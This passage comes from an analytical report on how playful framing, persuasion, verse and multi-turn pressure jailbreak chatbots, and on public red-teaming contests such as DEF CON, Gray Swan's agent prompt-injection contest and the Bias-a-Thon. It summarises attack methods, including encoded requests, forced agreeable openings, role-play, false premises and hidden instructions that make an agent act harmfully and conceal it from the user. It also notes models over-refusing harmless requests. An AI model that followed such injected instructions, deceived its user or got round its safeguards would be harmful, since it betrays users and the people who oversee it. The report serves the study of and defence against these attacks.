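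| Full game attack (Hu and colleagues) | GPT-4o | 0% in the two categories tested | 85.9% | Any of five attempts |
| Handwritten verse (Bisconti and colleagues) | 25 models | Not reported | 62% | One try |
| Converted verse (Bisconti and colleagues) | 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% | One try |
| Persuasion, 2025 (Meincke and colleagues) | GPT-4o mini | 33.3% | 72.0% | Share of conversations |
| Persuasion, 2026 (Meincke and colleagues) | Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash | 35.3% | 51.3% | Share of conversations, including partial answers |

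The safest comparisons are within a row, between the rates with and without the framing. They work well for the joke, the converted verse, the persuasion experiments and the game added to role-play, but poorly for the full game attacks, where the difference also includes the effects of the role-play or disguise and the adaptation. The two rows for Sun's full attack are also comparable with each other because they share the same requests and judge. In those rows, Claude 3.5 was considerably more resistant than GPT-4o.

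Most other comparisons between rows are unreliable. The 99.6% and 85.9% for GPT-4o don't show that game theory works better than a competition, because the requests, the judges and the use of images all differed. The 62% for handwritten verse doesn't show that a skilled poet does better than a language model, because the handwritten poems contained different requests from the converted ones.

Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 mini were tested in both the verse experiment and the 2026 persuasion experiment. Verse changed each model's attack success rate by less than 2 points, while persuasion raised the average across the three models in its experiment by 16 points. The choice of requests alone could explain this gap. The two models refused nearly all of the verse study's requests when they were written in prose, whereas the persuasion study deliberately used requests that its models sometimes refused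 and sometimes complied with.

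## Why a playful frame might weaken a refusal, and what defends against it

Cisneros-Velarde's joke made Gemma 3 27B about 25 times as likely to give an unsafe answer, but only doubled the rate of unsafe answers for Llama 3.3 70B. Verse made Claude Haiku 4.5 more cautious than prose did. An explanation of why playful framing works must also explain why it often fails. The three main candidate explanations lead to different defences.

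### Gaps in training, competing aims and divided attention

Cisneros-Velarde favours mismatched generalisation, an explanation from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023). A model learns to read and write from an enormous range of text, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples. It is therefore able to answer some requests that its safety training didn't cover, and it treats them like any other request.

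Wei and colleagues tested this with requests in a standard computer encoding, which looks like gibberish to a person. GPT-4 answered 34% of 32 harmful requests when they were encoded and 3% when they were in plain English. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3% of the encoded requests, because it usually couldn't read them. The weakness appeared only in the model that could read the encoding, as mismatched generalisation predicts.

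If this explanation applies to jokes, familiar ones should fail to get past guardrails where new ones succeed, and developers should be able to fix the problem by adding playful requests to safety training. Claude Haiku 4.5's caution would make sense if Anthropic had trained it on harmful verse. But jokes are a less obvious gap in safety training than encoded messages, because jokes are common in ordinary text and Cisneros-Velarde left each harmful request in plain English. The explanation holds only if safety training included few harmful requests told as jokes, which outsiders can't easily check.

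Wei and colleagues' other explanation is competing objectives. Developers train a model to continue text naturally, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can make these aims conflict. GPT-4 answered 25% of the harmful requests when it was given rules that excluded the usual ways of refusing, and none when the rules were reversed. It answered 22% when made to open its reply with an agreeable phrase, compared with 6% when made to open with a plain greeting, a difference of only five requests.

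On this account, a model may detect that a joke contains a harmful request and answer anyway, because its training to stay in the comic scene outweighs its training to refuse. A game that more strongly prompts the model to play along should then cause more failures, even if the model has seen the game before. Giving the model a harmless way to play along should remove much of the problem.

The attention account is more speculative. Keeping up a comic voice or tracking the rules of a game may take processing that the model would otherwise use to check whether a request is harmful. If so, any demanding task, playful or not, should weaken refusals, and giving the model time to reason should restore them. There is little evidence for this. Wei and colleagues found that harmful requests surrounded by unrelated instructions succeeded 44% of the time on GPT-4 and 47% on Claude v1.3. They treated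 this as mismatched generalisation, since safety training probably contained few such prompts.

Many results fit more than one explanation. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attacks that a model resists individually, reasoning that a combination is further from anything in safety training. But competing objectives also predicts that combinations will work, because several reasons to answer may together outweigh a refusal when none would alone. All three explanations, in their simplest forms, suggest that adding humour to a prompt should help an attack, but it rarely did in Cisneros-Velarde's experiment. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the specific reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood, which still seems right.

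### A formula for the conflict

Sun and colleagues express the idea of competing objectives as a formula. Suppose that a model can give either a safe answer or a risky one. Let S be the safety advantage of refusing, T the game's reward for answering, λ the weight that this reward carries, and β how sharply the model follows its preferences. The odds of the risky answer are

exp(β(λT − S)),

and its probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds. With S = 3, the formula gives:

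| Weighted reward of the game (λT) | Risky answer, β = 1 | Risky answer, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 27% | 12% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 73% | 88% |
| 6 | 95% | 99.8% |

The risky answer becomes more likely than not when λT exceeds S, which Sun and colleagues call the "template-over-safety flip". A higher β makes the change more abrupt. The formula also shows how attacks might combine. With β = 1, two framings with rewards of 1.5 each would succeed 18% of the time separately and, if their rewards added up, 50% of the time together.

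The formula describes how a model behaves but does not show what happens inside it. Sun and colleagues say they assume only that the model's behaviour responds to context and incentives, and nothing about its true internal goals.

The formula can also fit almost any result. With β = 1 and success rates treated as probabilities, the pooled results in the humour experiment give S ≈ 3.8 and λT ≈ 4.0 for Gemma 3 27B, and S ≈ 3.2 and λT ≈ 0.8 for Llama 3.3 70B. Even Claude Haiku 4.5's drop from 2.3% to 0.6% under verse fits if the reward for answering is about −1.4. These fits are perfect because the formula has two adjustable numbers for each pair of success rates, so they are no evidence that the explanation is right.

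A better test would estimate the numbers from some requests and use them to predict the results for others. If a joke were worth 4 on every request, it would succeed 73% of the time where S = 3 but only about 2% of the time where S = 8, so it should have almost no effect on the requests a model refuses most firmly. The test would need a lot of data, because at S = 8 the plain request would succeed only about once in 3,000 tries.

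### Looking inside the model

Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity, might distinguish between the explanations more directly. No published study appears to have used it to compare the same harmful request with and without a joke. Wei and colleagues had no access to the internals of GPT-4 or Claude, and they left open whether interpretability could explain the results of safety training.

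The closest evidence is about refusals in general. Wu and colleagues cite research suggesting that a model's safety depends heavily on the first few words of its refusal. They also suggest that once a reply has begun agreeably, the internal mechanisms that produce fluent text may suppress a refusal. This fits the competing-objectives explanation, but it is about how the reply begins, which a funny prompt doesn't necessarily control.

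A study could test these explanations directly by measuring the internal signal that normally accompanies a harmful request. Mismatched generalisation would be more likely if the signal disappeared when the request came inside a joke, and competing objectives would be more likely if the signal stayed strong but the model answered anyway. If the signal faded as the task became harder, regardless of tone, that would support the attention account.

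Developers already use signals of this kind. When OpenAI strengthened the safeguards for GPT-5.6, it added classifiers that read internal activity to detect cyber abuse. A model's internal activity can evidently contain information about misuse, but that doesn't show that the information affects whether the model refuses.

### Training a model to joke back

If playful prompts work by making a refusal compete with playing along, a model could avoid the conflict by playing along harmlessly. Wu and colleagues' method, HumorReject, trains models to do this. When asked for a bomb tutorial, one of their models described a troupe of dancing squirrels.

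The training data consisted of 200 harmful and 200 harmless requests, each with a preferred and a rejected reply. For harmful requests, the preferred reply was a harmless joke by GPT-4o and the rejected one was a harmful answer from a model with few restrictions. For harmless requests, the preferred reply was an ordinary answer and the rejected one was a joke, so that the model would not joke about everything. The researchers trained two small older models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, and compared the results with three other training methods. Each cell below gives the figure for Llama first and Mistral second:

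| Training method | Safe replies when the attack pushes for an agreeable opening | Safe replies when the attack disguises the request | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 63.2% / 6.6% | 41.0% / 21.0% | 95.2% / 97.2% |
| DeepAug | 60.2% / 31.2% | 68.0% / 32.3% | 60.4% / 38.0% |
| DeRTa | 83.2% / 62.0% | 73.3% / 43.0% | 72.4% / 25.6% |
| Circuit Breaker | 97.4% / 90.6% | 89.0% / 89.7% | 95.6% / 96.4% |
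| HumorReject | 98.8% / 96.6% | 84.0% / 96.0% | 94.8% / 94.0% |

HumorReject did very well, although Circuit Breaker, which redirects the internal activity that leads to harmful output, was close behind or slightly ahead on several measures. Wu and colleagues write that HumorReject beat every other defence on every attack that pushed for an agreeable opening, but in three of their ten comparisons another defence was one point ahead.

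HumorReject increased over-refusal only slightly. Of 250 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, the Llama model answered one fewer after the training and the Mistral model eight fewer. HumorReject's clearest advantage over Circuit Breaker came when the researchers put a harmful instruction before each question in a general knowledge test. With Circuit Breaker, accuracy fell from 58.4% to 25.8% on Llama and from 47.4% to zero on Mistral. With HumorReject, it fell by only 2.6 points on Llama and 4.8 on Mistral.

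To test whether the humour mattered, Wu and colleagues trained another copy of Llama in the same way but replaced the jokes with a standard refusal. Under their strongest attack, the joking model gave safe replies 95% of the time and the refusing model 3% of the time, a gap far too large to be chance. Variety may explain some of the gap, because the refusing model learned the same sentence for all 200 harmful requests, while the joking model learned a different reply for each. Training a third model on varied, serious changes of subject would show how much the humour itself contributed.

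These results best support the competing-objectives explanation for attacks that control the start of a reply. An absurd story is a more natural continuation of an agreeable opening than a refusal is. The results are much weaker evidence about requests framed as jokes, because only one attack in the study involved humour. That prompt asked for both a serious answer and a funny one, and both trained models gave safe replies 99% of the time. The researchers designed the attack, and outsiders with more time might find a more effective one.

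The defence sometimes failed. When one request was written as unfinished computer code, a trained model outlined a post urging parents to feed honey to babies, which can cause fatal botulism. The automated judge may have missed other failures. Wu and colleagues asked people to check only the nine of 200 replies on which two candidate judges disagreed, so nobody checked for mistakes that both judges made.

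The study also did not measure whether a joke was a suitable reply. Someone in distress who asks about self-harm needs a serious response, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that joking risks trivialising serious concerns. Cui and colleagues found that the jokes can also become offensive when such models are exposed to examples of offensive humour.

### Training on more kinds of attack

If the problem is a gap in safety training, the obvious remedy is to train on more kinds of attack. Claude v1.3 illustrates the risk of training too narrowly. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. The most effective role-play prompt in their study, from a jailbreak-sharing website, worked on 75% of requests to GPT-4 and none to Claude v1.3.

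However, Claude also refused a harmless request inside the same role-play prompts. It seems to have learned to reject the framing without checking what the user was asking for. It also remained open to other attacks. For each of the 32 harmful requests, at least one of the 28 methods the researchers tried got an answer.

Newer training is much broader. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, describes training Astra to resist jailbreaks and testing it against automated attackers. Some tests used fixed prompts, half of which came from an attacker that had supplied no training data. Others used attackers that adapted over several turns and differed considerably from those used in training. Astra passed these tests only if it gave no unsafe help in any of the attacker's allowed attempts. It did better than earlier models on both kinds of test, which is good evidence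 that its resistance extends beyond the attacks it trained on.

OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison may overstate Astra's improvement because, at least in the fixed-prompt tests, OpenAI used prompts designed to defeat earlier GPT models. The rates also don't describe ordinary use, because the prompts were deliberately difficult and OpenAI turned off the separate safeguards that protect its products.

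Astra became more resistant, and OpenAI still found it less likely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 to refuse harmless requests or add needless warnings. But OpenAI also trained Astra to be more conservative with users flagged as potentially high risk, so anyone flagged by mistake may have more harmless requests refused.

Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Better training can evidently make a model less likely both to comply with malicious requests and to refuse legitimate ones, but it doesn't always do both.

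Astra's improvement supports mismatched generalisation as an explanation, since wider training helped against attacks that were new to the model. It doesn't rule out competing objectives, because training on many attacks could also strengthen refusals in general, which means a higher S in Sun and colleagues' formula. OpenAI's published tests don't isolate jokes, games or verse, so they can't show whether a playful request is now more likely to succeed than a plain one.

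### Classifiers that stand outside the joke

Competing objectives and the attention account both suggest that a separate classifier should resist playful framing, because it has only one task and doesn't have to write the joke or win the game. Under mismatched generalisation, it could still fail when it meets comic text that its training didn't cover.

Research on judge models, which do similar work, favours mismatched generalisation as the explanation here. *Know Thy Judge* found that rewriting harmful replies as stories made three judges miss many more of them. The judges were not taking part in the story, so pressure to play along probably doesn't explain the misses. Wei and colleagues argue that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect, because a less capable filter may be unable to understand something that the chatbot can write.

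Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers for its most capable public models. It says the classifiers for Claude Fable 5 cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities into another model. After internal and external testing, Anthropic concluded that breaking Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards was extremely difficult but not impossible. It reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the later Fable 5.1.

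Because Fable 5.1 is better at hacking, Anthropic chose a wide safety margin and accepts that the classifiers will block some harmless or borderline uses. They wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, but are still more likely to trigger than those on Claude Opus 5. Blocks can come at a bad time. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude blocked researchers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

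### Chatbots under pressure over several turns

The same article, published in July 2026, reports that Cisco researchers got past safeguards on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns of conversation by gradually steering the chatbots toward information about biological weapons. The article's headline gives attack success rates of up to 88%.

That number appears to come from a broader Cisco study published in May. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 commercial models from five developers. They sent each model 2,006 single prompts and made 6,986 attacks in longer conversations, where the attacker could adapt to the replies. The results for some of the models were:

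| Model | Single prompts that succeeded | Attacks over several turns that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The 88% figure in the headline is for one version of Grok and covers many kinds of harmful request. No Claude model exceeded 16.2%. The May study doesn't support reading 88% as the chance that ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would help with a biological weapon, though a reader could easily take it that way.

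The rates are also per attack, and each conversation contained about 4.8 attacks on average. If attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded independently 11.2% of the time, about 43% of conversations would include at least one success. Successes probably cluster in some conversations, so the true share may be lower, but a user who keeps trying has a better than 11.2% chance of succeeding at least once.

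Cisco has an interest in these findings because it sells AI Defense, a product that tests and protects companies' AI systems, and buyers have more reason to want it if chatbots look unsafe. In November, Chang and Varakantam (2026) announced in *Cisco AI Defense to Add Anthropic's Claude Mythos for AI Red Teaming* that the product would use one of Anthropic's models, which gives Cisco a commercial tie to a developer it had tested. Amy Chang is an author of both documents. This does not make the figures wrong, and Conley and Chang acknowledge several limits. They tested models without the filters and instructions that products add, chose many prompts because they were difficult, and did not recheck the labels their testing system assigned.

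The results also don't isolate the effect of a longer conversation, because the single prompts and the longer attacks were different tests. All three Amazon models did better over several turns, which would be odd if only the conversation length had changed. *Adaptive Adversaries*, a study of AI agents, made a cleaner comparison by keeping the scenarios, attackers and scoring fixed. The attack success rate rose from 0–1% after the first turn to 8.3–19.0% over 15 rounds. But the agents had no memory of earlier rounds, so gradual steering can't explain the rise. Extra tries might explain much of it, since 15 independent tries, each with a 1% chance of success, would produce at least one success about 14% of the time.

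Grok provides a rough test of the attention account. In otherwise identical multi-turn tests, its failure rate was almost 45 percentage points lower with reasoning turned on. The account predicts this drop if reasoning gives the model more processing for safety. But reasoning might also help a model recognise an unfamiliar attack or apply its rules when objectives conflict, so the result also fits other explanations.

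Of the multi-turn strategies Conley and Chang tested, role-play is the closest to a playful frame. It had the highest success rate, at 29.9%, and gradual escalation had the lowest, at 20.0%. But each strategy's success rate differed by at least 79 percentage points between the most and least resistant models, so the choice of model mattered far more than the choice of strategy.

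## Interviews and contests: who probes chatbots and what they find

In the experiments with the prisoner's dilemma and other competitions, the prompt contained a game that the model played. Contests are games for the testers, who win points or prizes by making a chatbot fail, and their prompts can be entirely serious. Contests and interviews therefore mainly provide evidence about who the testers are, what they look for and which failures they notice.

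### Why people probe chatbots

*Summon a Demon and Bind It* (Inie, Stray and Derczynski, 2023) draws on interviews with 28 people who deliberately made language models misbehave. The interviews took place in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release, and the journal PLOS ONE published the study in January 2025. The interviewees included professional red-teamers, professors, an artist, a game designer and someone who handled inventory at a cannabis farm.

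More than half of the interviewees probed models just for fun, usually in their own time. Many were curious about what the models could do, and many worried about what might happen if nobody tested them openly. Some did it for work or hoped to find work. Many also mentioned the attention, including one who reached about 100,000 people by posting a rap song that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of *The Canterbury Tales*.

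Several interviewees doubted that offensive language, which gets most of the publicity, was the most serious harm, and worried more about misinformation and automated hacking. One did not care whether an AI said racist things, but did care whether developers who tried to stop it could succeed. Gaumond and Wittes similarly see hateful stories as a stand-in for other failures.

The researchers sorted 35 techniques into 12 strategies and grouped those into five families. Testers change the language of a request, for instance by writing it as computer code, or use rhetoric such as persuasion. They describe an imaginary world with different rules, or turn the request into fiction. They also exploit the way chatbots work, for example by asking again until they get a different reply. Poems and games both belong to one strategy, switching genres. Fun was a common motive, but playful framing was only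 one of the testers' methods.

Interviews like these can establish that people use a strategy and what reasons they give for it, but not how common it is or how often it works. Inie and colleagues mostly avoid giving numbers for this reason. Most of the testers kept no organised record of their prompts and results, so they could hardly have supplied a success rate. One interviewee described people who regenerate a reply 100 times, get 12 toxic ones and call the model 12% toxic, even though the figure applies only to that prompt.

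The choice of interviewees also affects the findings. The researchers approached the people who were most active in online discussions of jailbreaking, then asked them to suggest others. They stopped when further interviews added little, which may have happened because the interviewees all belonged to the same circle. The testers borrowed ideas from each other, and one estimated that the active community was at most a dozen people on Twitter. The researchers also approached 12 women and other non-male testers, but only four agreed to take part.

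Inie and colleagues define this kind of red-teaming as non-malicious, partly because of whom they recruited. They studied people who shared their jailbreaks openly, and they acknowledge that participants were unlikely to confess to a crime in an interview.

### The Bias-a-Thon

Pennsylvania State University ran a 20-day contest in autumn 2023 in which students and staff tried to draw biased replies from any AI tool they liked. *Hey GPT, Can You be More Racist?* (Guo, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues, 2024) reports that 52 people submitted 75 valid prompts, each with a screenshot and an explanation of the bias. Votes from the university community and an expert panel decided four prizes of $250 to $1,000.

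Penn State's *Lay intuition as effective at jailbreaking AI chatbots as technical methods* describes a contest in which many of the prompts asked for nothing offensive, despite the mention of jailbreaking in the title. One contestant requested ten love stories and found gay couples under-represented. The winning entry showed that models judged a person with clear skin more trustworthy than one with acne. Such requests break no rule, so refusals don't protect against biased answers. The same is true when models add stereotyped punchlines to innocent jokes.

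A screenshot shows one reply, so the researchers checked whether the bias would appear again. They excluded nine prompts, mostly for low quality, and tested the other 66 on nine models. They turned 35 of these into a choice between two options, asked each model 20 times, and calculated

|p₁ − p₂|,

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of runs in which the model chose each option. A prompt counted as reproducible if the score exceeded 0.4 on any of the nine models, which requires the same choice in at least 15 of 20 runs. The other 31 prompts asked for free text, and a single biased reply from any model was enough. By these rules, 53 of the 66 prompts (80%) were reproducible.

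The threshold was lenient. A model that chose by tossing a coin would pass it about 4.1% of the time, and the chance that at least one of nine such models would pass is

1 − (1 − 0.0414)^9 ≈ 32%.

Five of the nine models had average scores between 0.6 and 0.76, while coin-tossing would give about 0.18, so chance doesn't explain the whole result. But a consistent preference isn't necessarily a bias. One contestant's evidence was that a chatbot preferred hiring a language model over a data science student to analyse data, which might be a reasonable choice.

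A low score can mislead too. Llama 2 averaged 0.01, far below the score that random choices would produce. To get such an even split, a model would probably have to choose by position, such as always taking the first option, or decline to choose. Guo and colleagues concluded that the Llama models were less prone to bias than others but that newer versions were becoming more biased, though the newer versions may just have been better at answering the question.

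Penn State reported that ordinary people's intuition was as effective at exposing bias as expert technical methods, such as computed strings of random-looking characters. The reproduction experiment did not support that comparison, because it included no technical attacks. It did show that people without specialist methods can find biases that appear in more than one model. Inie and colleagues cite a separate study of 92 people in which users without expertise also jailbroke chatbots, although those who rated their knowledge of jailbreaking higher tended to do better.

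### DEF CON 2023

The best-known public red-teaming event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Contestants tested eight language models from companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that they had 50 minutes for 21 tasks. *Generative Red Team Challenge*, the organisers' summary of the data, records 2,244 participants and 17,469 conversations.

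Contestants submitted a conversation for grading when they thought they had completed a task. They made 6,384 submissions, and graders accepted 2,702, or about 42%. The organisers report 45% without explaining the difference. The top three scorers each won a graphics card worth $4,500. The winner earned 510 points from 21 accepted submissions out of 24.

ITPro Today reports how success varied by task:

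| What the chatbot had to do | Submissions accepted |
|---|---|
| Get a calculation wrong | 76% |
| Present an invented place as real | 61% |
| Give false information about US law | 45% |
| Treat a minority and a majority group inconsistently through overcorrection | 40% |
| Call one group of people less valuable than another | 24% |
| Excuse a human rights violation | 20% |

The 76% figure for calculations is the share of claimed successes that graders accepted. It does not measure how often chatbots get calculations wrong, because contestants had no reason to submit correct answers. The low rates at the bottom of the table probably reflect stronger guardrails, but they may also reflect disagreement between contestants and graders, who can check a sum but can easily differ over whether a reply excuses child labour.

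Leading questions worked better than elaborate tricks. When a contestant asked about the effects of Qatar being the world's biggest iron producer, which it isn't, the chatbot described the country's large ore reserves. Telling the chatbot to ignore its earlier instructions, a well-known trick, failed in all 580 attempts. An interviewee of Inie and colleagues had predicted that such direct commands would stop working sooner than attacks that exploit doubt about which reply is appropriate.

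The evidence on role-play is less clear. ITPro Today reports that chatbots mostly resisted familiar role-play characters. But the organisers' executive summary, reprinted in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), lists role-play and requests for stories among the strategies that succeeded. Developers may have trained their models to resist familiar characters while new stories still worked, as mismatched generalisation would predict. Neither account gives a success rate for new stories, so this explanation is a guess.

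False premises matter because people supply them without meaning to. Someone who believes Qatar leads the world in iron would ask the same question as the contestant. The organisers also warn that users who share their preferences and opinions may accidentally steer a chatbot toward the answer they want to hear.

The event provides little evidence about particular guardrails. Some companies supplied research models with little safety training, while others supplied systems with extra layers of protection, and the data do not show which company's system produced each reply.

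### Contests online

Many online contests give the model a secret and ask players to extract it. Grading is easy because the player either has the secret or doesn't. *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (2024) describes a published set of conversations from one such contest. Of the 65 attacking teams, 35 extracted at least one secret, but only 4% of the conversations succeeded.

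*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) found a similar gap on Crucible, a website that hosts security challenges. Individual queries succeeded 1.97% of the time, but users eventually solved 48.8% of the challenges they took on. Success rates for individual challenges ranged from 0.03% to 28%. 41% of users never solved a challenge.

Since 2025 the largest contests have moved from chatbots to agents, AI systems that can carry out tasks such as reading email or changing code. Gray Swan, a security company that tests models for several leading developers, runs many of these contests on its Arena platform. Its month-long contest in spring 2025 covered 22 models, and Gray Swan (2025) counted 1.8 million attempts, of which 62,000 (about 3.4%) succeeded.

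A later Arena contest tested indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent will read, such as an email (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*). To succeed, an attack had to make the agent do something harmful and, in nearly all scenarios, hide this from the user in its final reply. Across 41 scenarios, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

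This failure differs from a jailbreak because the attacker isn't the user, and the user has asked for nothing forbidden. The contest can't show whether a joke weakens a refusal. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper, which tested their companies' models among others.

The rates from these contests depend heavily on what the organisers count:

| Contest | Narrower measure of success | Broader measure of success |
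|---|---|---|
| DEF CON 2023 | 15% of conversations | 42% of submissions |
| SaTML 2024 | 4% of conversations | 54% of teams |
| Crucible | 2.0% of queries | 48.8% of challenges a user took on |
| Agent contest (Dziemian and colleagues) | 3.2% of attempts | 12.8% of submissions |

People who drop out create a similar problem. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) describes a ten-day contest in September 2025 that attracted 504 registrants, of whom 217 tried at least one of its 11 challenges. About 98% of those 217 players solved the introductory task, and 34% of them, or about 15% of all registrants, solved the last one.

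The AI security company Gray Swan began the newest large contest in October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes for indirect prompt injection and new scenarios scheduled through 2 November. Kahn (2026) lists Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI as sponsors (*AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The article appeared while the contest was still running and does not include results.

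### How scoring shapes the findings

Contestants look for attacks that earn points. In HackAPrompt, a large online contest in 2023, the goal was almost always to make a model print one fixed phrase. Inie and colleagues question whether this goal influenced contestants' strategies. It probably did, since an attack that makes a model print a phrase may not make it explain something.

Gray Swan's spring 2025 contest rewarded the total number of successes, speed, and being first to break a model, according to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Rewarding the total encourages people to reuse attacks that work. In the later contest, Dziemian and colleagues removed exact duplicates, but an attack with one word changed could still count as new. They also found attack strategies that worked across 21 of the 41 scenarios, so the 8,648 successes may represent far fewer distinct weaknesses.

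Speed prizes, by contrast, favour methods that contestants already know over slower exploration. In a January 2026 contest in Singapore, the first person to solve a task received the most points, according to the *Challenge Report* (2026) from IMDA, the government agency that regulates the country's digital media. The rules also banned collaboration, although the testers in the interviews relied heavily on each other's ideas.

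DEF CON changed the incentives in its red-teaming contest in 2024. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, an account by one of the winners, says the organisers wanted major flaws in a language model, not just single jailbreaks. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), contestants earned cash by showing that the documentation of OLMo, an open model, needed to disclose something about the model's purpose, abilities or hazards. One funny screenshot would rarely be enough, because a contestant would need to show a pattern that the documentation had missed.

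Organisers also influence the results through their choice of tasks. Tech Policy Press' *What OpenAI's Latest Red-Teaming Challenge Reveals About the Evolution of AI Safety* objects that a focus on hypothetical worst cases can overshadow harms that are already happening. At DEF CON, the task to extract a hidden credit card number attracted 2,350 conversations, while the one on overcorrection attracted 191. Because participants put much less effort into the overcorrection task, it would probably have produced fewer findings even if the problem were just as common.

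### Why contests can't measure everyday failures

Contests record conversations in which people are trying to make a chatbot fail, so the results don't show how often ordinary users meet a failure. To estimate that, a researcher would need to sample ordinary conversations and grade them all, including the uneventful ones. Some contest prompts resemble everyday questions, such as the one with the false premise about Qatar, but nobody can calculate the everyday failure rate without knowing how often users ask such questions.

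Contestants also have advantages that real attackers may lack. In the agent contest, they could read the conversation before planting their instructions, and they knew exactly which action the agent had to take. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, not an estimate of real-world frequency. That bound is doubtful, though, because a criminal with more time or money might do better than people competing for a share of $40,000. Successes also accumulated steadily throughout the contest, so the contestants had apparently not run out of attacks.

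An overall rate can also hide large differences in skill. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that a small number of skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. Suppose that a few experts made half of the attempts and succeeded 6% of the time, while everyone else succeeded 0.4% of the time. The overall rate would be

0.5 × 6% + 0.5 × 0.4% = 3.2%.

That matches the contest's overall rate, but it would describe neither the experts nor the others.

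Comparisons between models in the same contest are more useful, as long as the models are treated similarly. The organisers of the agent contest hid the models' names and chose each participant's default model effectively at random. Most models faced between 130 and 160 testers. But in the spring 2025 contest, OpenAI's o3 joined late, which may have inflated its failure rate because testers had had time to practise.

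### What varied testers add to automated testing

Automated testing is easy to repeat and can find new kinds of attack. In *OpenAI built GPT-Red to hack its own AI, and hid it*, Constantin (July 2026) reported that OpenAI's automated attacker had found a class of attack that its team had never seen. But somebody still has to decide what the attacker should look for, because a system rewarded for hijacking agents has no incentive to test whether a chatbot trusts people with acne.

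Fixed sets of test prompts are limited because developers can learn to block them. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that contests help because people adapt to each defence. It also reports that attacks developed against more resistant models often worked on weaker ones, but not the other way round. A skilled tester who breaks a resistant model can therefore help the developers of many others.

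Testers who speak different languages can find failures that English tests miss. In the Singapore contest, more than 80 people from 14 countries tried to extract protected information from the same seven simulated applications in English and in a regional language. Techniques that relied on unusual ways of writing text succeeded on 21.6% of attempts in English and 52.5% in the regional languages. Appeals to social and cultural norms succeeded less often in the regional languages (26.3%) than in English (37.6%).

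The contrast was sharpest in Khmer, the main language of Cambodia. In one comparison, reported in IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026), testers needed more than an hour and 58 techniques to succeed in English, while a simple question in Khmer worked immediately. This may exaggerate the difference, because the prompts were not translations of each other and the testers could apply what they had learned in one language to the other. Still, translating one successful prompt into every language would not have been an adequate test, because the approach that quickly exposed a weakness in Vietnamese didn't produce comparable results on the Malay version.

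Specialist knowledge can also help. One Bias-a-Thon contestant with a master's degree in religious studies looked for bias by asking about that subject, where they could more easily spot superficial or one-sided answers. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (2025) treats public participation as a way to put communities' own concerns at the centre of testing. But opening a contest to the public isn't enough to achieve this. Everyone in the Bias-a-Thon belonged to one university, and Guo and colleagues acknowledge that its findings may not apply to a broader group of users.

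Contests may also be losing some of the variety of contestants that made the early ones useful. A community college student at DEF CON in 2023 told NPR that anyone could take part because contestants needed only words (republished by Michigan Public, 2023). The best tester on Gray Swan's original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. Matt Fredrikson, the company's chief executive, told Kahn that attacking agents now takes much more technical skill, and that fewer people are both able and willing to test leading models. The company has added beginner challenges and training certificates, and Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could still become fairly competent without years of experience.

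## Does public probing work like peer review?

Many people who probe chatbots do it uninvited and publish what they find. One defence of this habit compares it to peer review, in which independent experts criticise a paper before a journal publishes it. The argument goes like this:

1. Developers miss failures in their own systems.
2. Independent critics find some of those failures.
3. Publishing the failures pushes developers to correct them.
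4. So public probing improves chatbots, as review improves papers.

### Who makes the argument

Gaumond and Wittes quote OpenAI's head of policy, who said in 2019 that many outsiders were better than the company at imagining malicious uses of a model. They also thought their results should be a red flag for OpenAI. But they described their testing as "kind of white-hat hacking", meaning hacking meant to help the system's owner, and never mentioned peer review.

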